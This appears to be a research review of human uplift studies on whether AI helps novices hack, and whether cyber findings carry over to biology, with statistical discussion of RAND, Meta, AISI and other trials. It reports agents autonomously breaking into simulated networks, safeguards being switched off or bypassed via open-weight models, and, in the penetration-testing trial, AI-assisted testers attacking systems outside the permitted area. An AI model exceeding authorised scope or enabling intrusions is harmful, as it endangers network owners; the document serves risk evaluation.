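# Do findings about AI help for novices in hacking carry over to biology and other hazardous fields?

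## What an uplift study measures

A human uplift study measures how access to AI changes what people can do. Researchers give one group a task and an AI system, give a similar group the same task without the AI, and compare the results. Many of these studies cover ordinary work such as programming, legal services or customer support. Others test whether AI could help someone with little training do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or produce a pathogen. Governments and AI developers use the results when they decide how to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

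Findings about AI and hacking changed within a year. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) reported on a trial at the research institute RAND in which 157 people attempted security challenges, half of them using 2025 chatbots. They found little uplift distinguishable from chance. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks themselves by running tools and reacting to the results. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour.

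In hacking, chatbots that barely helped gave way within a year to agents that did the whole job, but that may not carry over to biology. A hacker usually learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, while a biologist may wait weeks, and nobody can responsibly test a real weapon to see if it functions. The two RAND studies also measured different things. The trial compared people with other people, while the re-test had no participants or comparison group, so it measured the AI, and only indirectly what a person could do with it.

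### Uplift, novices and control groups

Uplift is how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task, compared with their performance with only the other resources available to them. It can be zero or negative.

Researchers prefer a randomised controlled trial to establish that the AI caused the change. They randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets the AI, or a control group, which does not. If participants chose for themselves, the keener and more technical ones might pick the AI and then do better for unrelated reasons. Random assignment evens out such differences on average.

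A novice is a participant with little or no training in the field under test, though the exact criterion varies by study. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques of their trial. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) relied on participants' own reports that they had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Of their 57 participants, 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program, and some had worked on testing language models. A novice in biology may therefore be experienced with AI, which matters in a study of AI use.

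In both studies the control group could search the internet but not use AI, which is the usual arrangement but not the only one. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running uplift studies and heard of control groups with basic search, with other software, and with access to human experts. If the control group can consult a helpful expert, the measured uplift may shrink even though the AI is the same.

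The word "uplift" causes trouble of its own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for this kind of trial, describes four conflicting uses:

- RAND researchers apply the word to any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI.
- The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors and real-world harmful tasks.
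- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without a methodological definition.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rarely uses it, and then means the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants at all.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, uses "capability uplift" in another sense, to mean the AI system's own ability to perform complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. A claim that a model "provides uplift" may therefore refer to a trial result, a judgement about threats, or a test score.

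The proposed standards favour "treatment effect", a neutral term from medicine and economics, because "uplift" implies that people improve. Paskov and colleagues keep "uplift" but call it a misnomer, since some trials find no improvement. The word does little harm if researchers are willing to report negative uplift.

### What counts as success

In most cyber studies, software can verify success without human judgement. The standard exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which participants attack a deliberately vulnerable system and, if they get in, recover a hidden string of characters. The software then checks the string.

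Much of the biology evidence comes from graded written answers or plans. Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to long design and coding tasks, and found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. A high mark on such a task shows that an answer matches the key or satisfies the grader, but not whether the person could carry out the plan. Graders may also give an answer higher marks because AI made it longer and more fluent, a risk that doesn't arise when success is verified by checking a string.

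The slowest kind of outcome is a measured physical result. Hong and colleagues had participants work in a real laboratory, or wet lab, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks were safe stand-ins that required skills like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who did not know which group each sample came from used instruments to test it against a set threshold. Even this outcome is far from the harm that people worry about. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, and the researchers caution that their results do not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or finish a whole project.

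### Reading the numbers

Suppose 20 out of 100 people succeed at a task without AI, and 30 out of another 100 succeed with it. The percentage-point difference is 30 minus 20, or 10 points. The risk ratio is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often something bad.) Both figures are correct, but "10 points more" sounds rather different from "50% more".

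A different 200 people would have produced somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. Here the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +22 points. It includes zero, so researchers would call the result statistically insignificant, meaning that chance alone could quite easily produce a gap of this size. But the result is also compatible with a true uplift of 20 points, so "no significant uplift" is a much weaker finding than "no uplift", though people often confuse the two.

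Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If AI truly raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, a trial with 100 people in each group would detect the effect just over a third of the time. Researchers would need nearly 300 people per group to reach the usual 80% power.

The difficulty of the task matters as much as the number of people. Make the invented task so hard that almost everyone fails, and keep the ratio the same:

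| Invented task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 10 points | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| Very hard | 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 1 point | 1.5 | 0.3 to 8.8 |

The second row shows a floor effect. So few people succeed in either group that a real difference would be hard to detect, and the interval is too wide to be of much use.

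In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 5 of 76 people did so without AI and 4 of 77 with it. The risk ratio is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The result is evidence against the very large effects that some people feared, but it doesn't settle whether AI had a modest effect. In the RAND cyber trial, almost nobody completed the harder attack chains (sequences of linked hacking steps) either, with or without AI.

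### Three kinds of validity

A precise number can still mislead, and researchers classify the possible problems by type of validity. Construct validity is how well the things a study uses and measures match what they are meant to represent, such as how well a capture-the-flag score reflects skill at real hacking. Internal validity is how well a study supports the claim that the AI, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups. External validity is how well the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI models.

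Secret AI use in the control group is a typical threat to internal validity. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI tools occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. An otherwise flawless trial gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question" if its outcome is badly chosen.

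To say that a result from hacking holds in biology is to make an ambitious claim about external validity, because the participants, the task and the measure of success all change at once. Results may not carry over even within a single field. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to causing harm does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

### Why tests of the AI alone do not settle it

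A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI model, with no human participant. Benchmarks are far quicker to run than trials. For some years, models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, so developers could argue that a system with less than expert knowledge was unlikely to turn a novice into a serious threat. They can no longer argue this, because in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts this result in an essay by a co-author of the laboratory trial.

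A high benchmark score does not support the opposite conclusion, that novices can now do what experts do. In the laboratory trial, participants given o3 and its main rivals completed the core tasks no more often than the control group. Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Of those with AI, 40% never uploaded an image for it to examine, although much of the work involved judging things by eye.

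The same loss occurs in written tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI, so the novices often failed to use some of the help available. Benchmarks can also underestimate how much AI helps people, because most allow the model one attempt at each question, while a person can spend hours with several models, comparing their answers and asking follow-up questions.

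A trial measures the combined effect of what the model can do and how well the participants use it. METR considers it an open question whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the study. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and outsiders can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

Agents weaken this objection to benchmarks for some tasks. When an agent does the hacking, its score is close to what its user could achieve, because the user does little beyond installing the software and typing a request. In a laboratory, somebody still has to handle the materials, so the gap between the model's score and the person's result remains.

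### Three parts of the transfer question

"Do the cyber findings carry over?" bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

On the easiest attack chain in the RAND trial, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points. There is little reason to expect the same gain in a laboratory, since the figure depends on how hard a task the researchers chose and how many people would have finished it without AI. The size of the effect varies even within biology. One study found a fourfold gain in accuracy on written tasks, while another, with models of roughly the same generation, found no detectable gain in completing the core laboratory tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats that contrast as a sign that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work, though the two studies also differed in their participants,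 time limits and scoring. If that interpretation is right, whether findings carry over depends more on the kind of task than on the field, and findings about hacking may carry over better to written biology tasks than to laboratory work.

An uplift study can also measure who gains from AI help and at what stage of the work. Aguirre and colleagues found a larger gain for novices than for technical participants on that easiest chain (18 points against 5), and AI helped novices most on the opening questions, while people were getting oriented. Hong and colleagues saw a result in the laboratory that looks related. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked, even though the group did not finish the core sequence more often. A pattern like this could hold across fields even if the sizes of the gains are unrelated. The evidence for it is thin so far, and the RAND researchers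 describe their own evidence of a larger gain for novices as limited.

The RAND re-test makes it pressing to ask how results change over time. Agents running on models available in April 2026 solved challenges that nearly everyone using an August 2025 chatbot had failed. Between the tests, the models improved and the chatbot, which could only advise, was replaced by agents that could act, so the two studies cannot show how much each change contributed. Biology has some evidence on model quality. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations with AI from the laboratory trial and found that the 2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. But better advice may not produce better laboratory work, and only a trial with people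 can show whether it does. Keeping such trials up to date is difficult. Developers launched four new frontier models while the laboratory study was running, and METR proposes repeating studies of this kind about every six months.

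## Cyber trials in which novices used chatbots

### The RAND trial

By 2025, security companies were reporting that AI models could help with parts of a cyberattack, and the first cases of real misuse had appeared. It was unclear whether AI mostly helped people who could already hack work faster or enabled people who couldn't hack to do so. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people below expert level.

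Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. They sorted the 157 participants into skill tiers and compared novices with a more technical group. According to Sperisen and colleagues, the more technical group included people with some background in cybersecurity.

Participants had eight hours for challenges in network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A series of questions led them through each attack chain. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI group used them as chatbots and had to carry out each step themselves. The developers' safeguards were on, and the models refused at least one request from half of the group. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped as sold, which may be less than they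 could have helped without safeguards.

So few people finished the harder chains that the ratio between the groups' success rates can't be estimated reliably, but the results do limit how much AI can have helped. If none of the roughly 78 people with AI had finished a chain, the true success rate for people like them would probably be below 4%, so AI could have added at most about 4 percentage points. A few finishers would raise that limit only slightly. This is fairly solid evidence that 2025 chatbots did not get novices through these harder attacks in a working day.

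The easiest chain, where AI added 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, is harder to interpret. Aguirre and colleagues describe their estimates for whole chains as generally insignificant, and a rough calculation shows why. If the two tiers were equal in size, with about 40 people in each using AI and 40 not, and around half of them finished, the 18-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The 13-point gap between the tiers would have a margin of about 31 points, because it combines the uncertainty of four groups instead of two. The real tiers may have differed in size, but 157 people are too few to estimate that gap precisely, however they were split.

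### Help with getting started

Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' larger gains on the opening questions "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. They therefore advise AI developers to concentrate on not enabling new would-be attackers, and companies to prepare for attackers who give up less easily.

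The pattern has other possible explanations. Everyone gets the first question in a chain but only some people reach the later ones, so the later estimates depend on fewer and probably more able participants. Early questions also tend to be easier, and the chatbots may have been better at easy questions wherever they appeared in the chain. A trial could separate these explanations by starting some participants halfway along the chain.

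*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) gives a closer view of what onboarding might involve. The case study followed one student at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria for almost a year. The student, one of the paper's two authors, had about six years of experience running computer systems but had never tried a capture-the-flag challenge. She worked with an AI agent rather than just a chatbot.

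After practising on beginner tasks, she attempted five challenges from the previous year's national competition and solved four, including the one rated hardest. She had not solved the fifth after ten hours and twenty attempts. One beginner challenge took her seven hours, compared with a mean of under two reported by other competitors, partly because the agent could not use a standard tool properly and she had to do some of the analysis by hand.

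Her account fits the onboarding idea well. She had found hacking competitions intimidating because she did not know where to begin. The AI laid out possible approaches, suggested an order of work and broke problems into small steps. By the end she could do beginner tasks by herself.

The study cannot show how much of this progress came from the AI, because nobody knows how far she would have got in a year with ordinary tutorials. The study compared her with 29 people who reported their own times in a survey on the competition's chat server. For some challenges, only four of them answered. More than two thirds had some experience of using AI in their work, so they were not a comparison group without AI. The case is useful mainly because it suggests a mechanism that a trial could test.

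*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) includes a similar anecdote about an occasional player at a competition that year. An AI assistant did not solve the challenge, but it named the type of problem and pointed to a known approach. The paper argues that the player would most likely have given up without this help. That is plausible, but it is a guess that would need a control group to check.

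### Why finishers' times can mislead

Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. These figures would be hard to trust even in a much larger trial, because they leave out everyone who failed.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but AI can change who finishes, so the finishers in one group may be a different sort of people from the finishers in the other. Take four invented people with an eight-hour limit:

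| Invented person | Without AI | AI cuts every time by a fifth | AI saves no time and one person gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2 hours | 1.6 hours | 2 hours |
| Second | 4 hours | 3.2 hours | 4 hours |
| Third | 6 hours | 4.8 hours | gives up |
| Slowest | would need 9, runs out of time | 7.2 hours | runs out of time |
| Mean among finishers | 4.0 hours | 4.2 hours | 3.0 hours |

In the middle column, AI helps all four people, but the finishers' average time gets worse because it now includes the slowest person. The finishers' average improves from four hours to three in the last column, even though AI speeds up nobody and leads one person to quit, perhaps by repeatedly refusing requests.

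In the RAND trial, more novices finished the easiest chain with AI than without it. The figure of 2.2 is an average that leaves out people who never finished, so it is too low if the extra finishers were slow and too high if AI frustrated some slower people into quitting. A safer method is to compare the share of each full group, including those who never finish, that had finished after one hour, two hours and so on.

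### Meta's study of 2024

Meta ran a smaller test when it released its Llama 3 models, two years before RAND published its trial. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 Meta employees, 31 of whom were experts in offensive security. The other 31 were novices only in a loose sense, because every participant had to be familiar with a Linux terminal, the text interface that hackers and programmers use.

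Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The chatbot had no safeguards and no connection to the hacking tools, so participants copied text between the two. The researchers divided each attack into four phases, from scanning the target to taking full control of it. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead corrected their reports using records of what they had typed.

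With AI, novices completed 22% more phases and finished each one about nine minutes faster, while experts completed 6% fewer phases and finished each one less than two minutes faster. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed all four phases in either hour. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, describes the uplift as "insignificant" for both groups.

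Comparing each person's results with and without AI is useful in hacking, where skill varies enormously, because a very able participant raises both sets of results. But in Meta's study the hour with AI always came second, although the researchers randomised which machine each person attacked first. Novices may have done better in the second hour just because they had warmed up in the first.

Other problems could have hidden a benefit from the AI. Wan and colleagues report that some sessions overran into participants' meetings, and that some people hesitated to interrupt the chatbot because they wanted to leave complete answers for the observers. Because practice pushed the result up and time pressure pushed it down, the effect of the AI can't be calculated from the results. Half the participants should have had the AI hour first. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect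 only large effects.

Neither the RAND trial nor Meta's study found clear uplift on complete attacks, but the two differ too much for RAND's to count as a replication. RAND's participants had better models, eight times as long, and different challenges, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges. A better chatbot could therefore have been considerably more helpful without the two studies revealing it.

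### Counting steps instead of finished attacks

Measuring how far people get can avoid a floor effect. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, did this with eight tasks, each divided into steps that experts had checked were feasible. "Script kiddie" is security slang for an attacker with little skill who relies on other people's code. AI that writes code on request could be especially useful to such a person.

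The researchers first tested ten AI models without human participants. Most of the models wrote working code, and they seldom refused. The researchers then had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks. Some had AI-written code, and others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), which is statistically significant, unlike most of RAND's results. The code group also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

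A second analysis of the same study was less conclusive. Che and colleagues calculated an effect for each of the eight tasks and combined them into a common-language effect size. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the code gets further than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 means no difference. The estimate was 0.59, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.72. Che and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to having only eight tasks. That is a fair explanation, but having so few tasks also means the study gives better evidence about those tasks than about others a novice might try.

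An attacker who gets from step three to step four of a six-step attack has still not broken in. The extra step matters if it keeps the person trying or if the remaining steps are easy, but the average does not show whether either is true. The partial progress in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way.

### Whether novices gain the most

RAND and Meta both estimated a larger gain for their less skilled participants. Che and colleagues found that, among people who had completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. A larger gain for less skilled people would matter a good deal for security, because they far outnumber skilled people. But some of the evidence for it could come from how researchers sort people into weak and strong.

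If researchers rank participants by how they did without AI, the bottom of the ranking will include some people who are weak and some who had a bad day or drew a task that did not suit them. The unlucky ones will tend to do better next time with or without AI, an effect known as regression to the mean. If Che and colleagues ranked people this way, part of the 47% would have appeared even if the code were useless. RAND and Meta sorted people by background, which avoids this problem, but their samples were too small to be conclusive.

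The largest dataset comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition run in November 2025 by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. Teams entered either as humans only or with AI agents under human supervision. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the company's report for security executives, compares 120 AI teams with 958 human teams that tried at least one of the 36 challenges. It found that 87 of the AI teams (72.5%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the human teams (46%).

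Teams chose whether to use AI, so this comparison was not controlled in the sense that matters here. The company nevertheless calls it the largest controlled comparison of its kind, and Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* uses similar language. More than half of the human teams that tried a challenge solved none, which suggests that many were casual entrants.

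Hack The Box's way of averaging makes the gap between AI teams and human teams look larger. AI teams solved 27% of challenges and human teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. But the report's most prominent figure is 3.2, which the company got by calculating a ratio for each challenge and averaging the ratios. Suppose 80% of AI teams and 50% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 4% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve a hard one. The ratios are 1.6 and 4, which average 2.8, although the AI teams' average solve rate is only about 1.65 times as high. Averaging ratios stops popular challenges from dominating, as the company intended, but it gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few teams solved.

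By that measure, the AI advantage shrinks from 3.2 times across all teams to 2.84 in the top quarter, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top twentieth. The company concludes that AI helps weaker teams most, but strong human teams were already solving many of the challenges, which left AI teams less room to outscore them. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. The top twentieth also included only six AI teams.

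Hack The Box also reports that AI teams in this top group solved challenges about 4.1 times faster. That figure includes only the teams that solved each challenge, so it has the same weakness as RAND's comparison of finishers. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median recorded solving time at the company's events fell from 26.1 hours in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. The company calls these figures "directional" because the set of challenges changed. There was also no group without AI to show how much solving times would have fallen anyway.

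In all of these studies, weaker participants appeared to gain more. The pattern is probably real, because an expert already knows most of what a chatbot would explain. But no cyber study here measures the difference well enough to give a useful estimate of its size.

### A trial with a coding agent

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest effect in a cyber trial in *Beyond Automation*, which gave people an agent instead of a chatbot. The trial covered penetration testing, in which a client lets security workers attack its network to find weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience of this work. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, a program that lets an AI model write and run code, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The other could use no AI. The matching guards against most of the best testers being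 put in one group, which could easily have happened under simple random assignment with only 40 people.

Both groups had eight hours, as in the RAND trial. The median score was 56.5 with AI and 13 without. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance about four times in 10,000. Everyone broke into the outer part of the network, but 13 of the 20 people with AI reached the internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without. The highest score went to someone without AI.

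Agents may not be the only reason for the contrast with RAND. Yu and colleagues used a newer model and matched participants on their penetration-testing experience instead of looking for novices. People with that experience may be better at directing an agent and noticing its errors. The task was also open-ended, with 128 findings that could earn points, so participants could show progress without completing an entire attack chain. Any of these differences could have made an effect easier to detect.

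The open-ended task also made success harder to judge, because there was no hidden string, or flag, for software to check. The researchers compared each claimed finding with recorded evidence, and two experts rated its severity. The two agreed on 115 of the 128 findings, and a third expert helped settle the rest. This process is closer to marking a written biology answer than to checking a flag. Cyber results are quick to verify partly because researchers usually choose tasks with results that software can check.

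AI also led people to scan or attack systems outside the permitted area. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did so, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. A score based only on successful findings would not reflect this.

Yu and colleagues also let the agent work on the same network alone. It scored 76, above the average for people who had its help, but never reached an internal machine. The researchers conclude that people and AI together can get further than either can separately. However, the comparison depends on one run by the agent. Seven of the 20 people who used the same agent also failed to reach an internal machine, so a single failure is weak evidence that the agent needed a person.

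## When AI agents took over the cyber tasks

### RAND's re-test

In June 2026, five months after its trial of chatbots ended, RAND published results for the same challenges with AI agents instead of people. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, the program that Yu and colleagues had given their testers, but ran it with Anthropic's own models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, while participants in the trial had eight hours. Running the agents on all of the challenges cost less than US$20 in total.

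The researchers typed plain requests that drew on no real knowledge of hacking, and otherwise stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that people without any expertise can now solve all the challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many systems that lack security updates "very soon, if not now".

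During the re-test, one model saved time and money by building on another model's earlier progress. Sperisen and colleagues warn that on real networks, a break-in that nobody fully cleaned up could make the next one cheaper. The reuse may also have made some of the re-test's times and costs lower than they would have been on a fresh system.

### From advice to delegation

A chatbot can only tell a novice what to do. The novice has to understand the advice, type the commands, notice what happened and describe it well enough for the chatbot to correct itself. Someone who doesn't recognise an important error message won't know to report it. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the output and tries something else if a command fails, so the novice's skill matters much less.

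Agents can also help by getting through failed attempts faster. In a hypothetical ten-step attack where each attempt at a step works a quarter of the time, each step would take four attempts on average. A person relaying messages between a chatbot and a computer, at 15 minutes per attempt, would need about ten hours, which is longer than RAND's participants had. An agent with no more hacking knowledge than the chatbot, at one minute per attempt, would need about 40 minutes. The agent can work this fast only because a computer shows almost at once whether a command worked. It is much less clear that anyone could delegate laboratory work in the same way.

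Delegation also means that researchers need to measure what share of novices can get an agent working. If the agent does everything, uplift is roughly that share multiplied by the agent's success rate, minus the success rate of novices without AI. On RAND's harder challenges, almost nobody succeeded without AI and the agents always did, so the uplift is roughly equal to the share. If the share were 60%, the uplift would be about 60 percentage points, compared with the 18 points that chatbots added on the easiest attack chain. RAND's conclusion about novices therefore depends on this share, which the re-test could not measure.

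### Whether novices could do the same

Researchers operated the agents, and at least two of them had worked on the original trial. They knew that the challenges were solvable and what a solution looked like, which makes it easier to persist and to notice that a program has stalled. A novice might wait for hours on a stalled program or give up.

Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting to install and run. They expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with the installation. That seems right, since installing ordinary commercial software is well documented and gives a chatbot no reason to refuse to help.

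Refusals could still stop some people later on, but developers can enforce safeguards only on models they run themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared such models with commercial ones on 70 short hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, an open-weight model released in June 2026 matched Opus 4.6, then four months old. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, concluded in August that a small set of closed models were no longer the only ones that could break into weakly defended company networks on their own.

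The trial by Yu and colleagues and the case of the student in Klagenfurt come closest to a direct test. In both, people with an agent sometimes still failed. But neither study used the models or challenges from RAND's re-test, so these failures are weak evidence against RAND's conclusion.

A small trial could settle this. Researchers would give novices an ordinary computer with no agent installed, state the goal in plain words, and record how many fail to install an agent, tell it what to do, or deal with a stalled process. A control group would attempt the same challenges without AI. Because agents finish quickly, participants would need hours rather than weeks.

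Even a successful trial of this kind would leave out defenders. Nobody was monitoring the systems in RAND's challenges or trying to remove the agents. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be helping defenders. They recommend that future tests include people or software that can detect an attack and respond, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

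They also suspect that capture-the-flag challenges are close to saturation, the point where the best agents solve every challenge and their scores no longer differ. This is a ceiling effect, the opposite of the floor effect that the harder challenges produced in the chatbot trial.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to link many steps by itself. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One required a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power plant.

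With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. All seven models worked as agents, so this improvement came from better models rather than a switch from chatbots to agents. Better models probably also explain a good part of the change between RAND's two studies. Running an August 2025 model as an agent on RAND's challenges would help show how much, and it would cost very little at RAND's prices.

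Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also helped, improving results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI notes that this requires no particular technical sophistication from the operator, so an unskilled attacker could partly make up for lack of skill with money.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. But AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered only 43% of the attack when measured by working time. On the industrial system, the most recent models completed an average of fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps.

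Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved all of RAND's challenges in the re-test, but with the smaller budget it got less than a third of the way through AISI's corporate network on average. RAND's challenges must have been considerably easier than taking over a whole network, so solving them did not show that a novice with the same model could take one over.

Newer models soon completed both ranges. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete the corporate attack, which AISI now estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder corporate range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

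| AISI's report | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Corporate, 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Corporate, 32 steps | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Industrial, 7 steps | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Corporate, 32 steps | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
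| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Some of the smaller differences in the table, such as three successes in ten versus six in ten, could easily be due to chance. The jump from no successes to 23 out of 23 on Zero Energy is far too large for chance to explain.

The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive said it had expected the range to hold for much longer, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Five hours was the fastest run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. The agents received no instructions beyond the goal.

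AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A novice using the public version would therefore face obstacles that were absent from the test. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

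Tests against defended targets have given more mixed results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks published in June, found that agents could complete some realistic attacks, but their results varied widely between runs and they left warning signs when the target had defences. In September the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models against a defended network without human guidance, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. The firm had deliberately withheld the supporting software that models normally run with. The title of an article in The Next Web, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, indicates that the ranking meant little once the models had such software.

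### Attacks outside the laboratory

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Zero Energy has since cast doubt on this, at least for a simulated network with no security team. By late 2026, real attackers were using agents too.

On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers were using ready-made programs, designed by security professionals for authorised testing, that direct an AI model through an intrusion. Johnson also quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look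 for one, and the agent broke in after 90 minutes. RAND's researchers did much the same on a practice system.

The case confirms that delegation works against some real targets, but it does not show that the attacker was a novice. An expert might give the same lazy instruction because a better one isn't needed. CrowdStrike's wider observation is about dozens of established groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents.

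A rise in attacks doesn't show that there are more attackers either. Suppose 100 people each try ten targets and break into 5% of them, making 50 break-ins. If agents let the same people try 200 targets each with the same success rate, there will be 1,000 break-ins. A trial that measured success per target would find no uplift, even though there were twenty times as many break-ins. Uplift trials and incident reports can therefore show different trends and both be correct.

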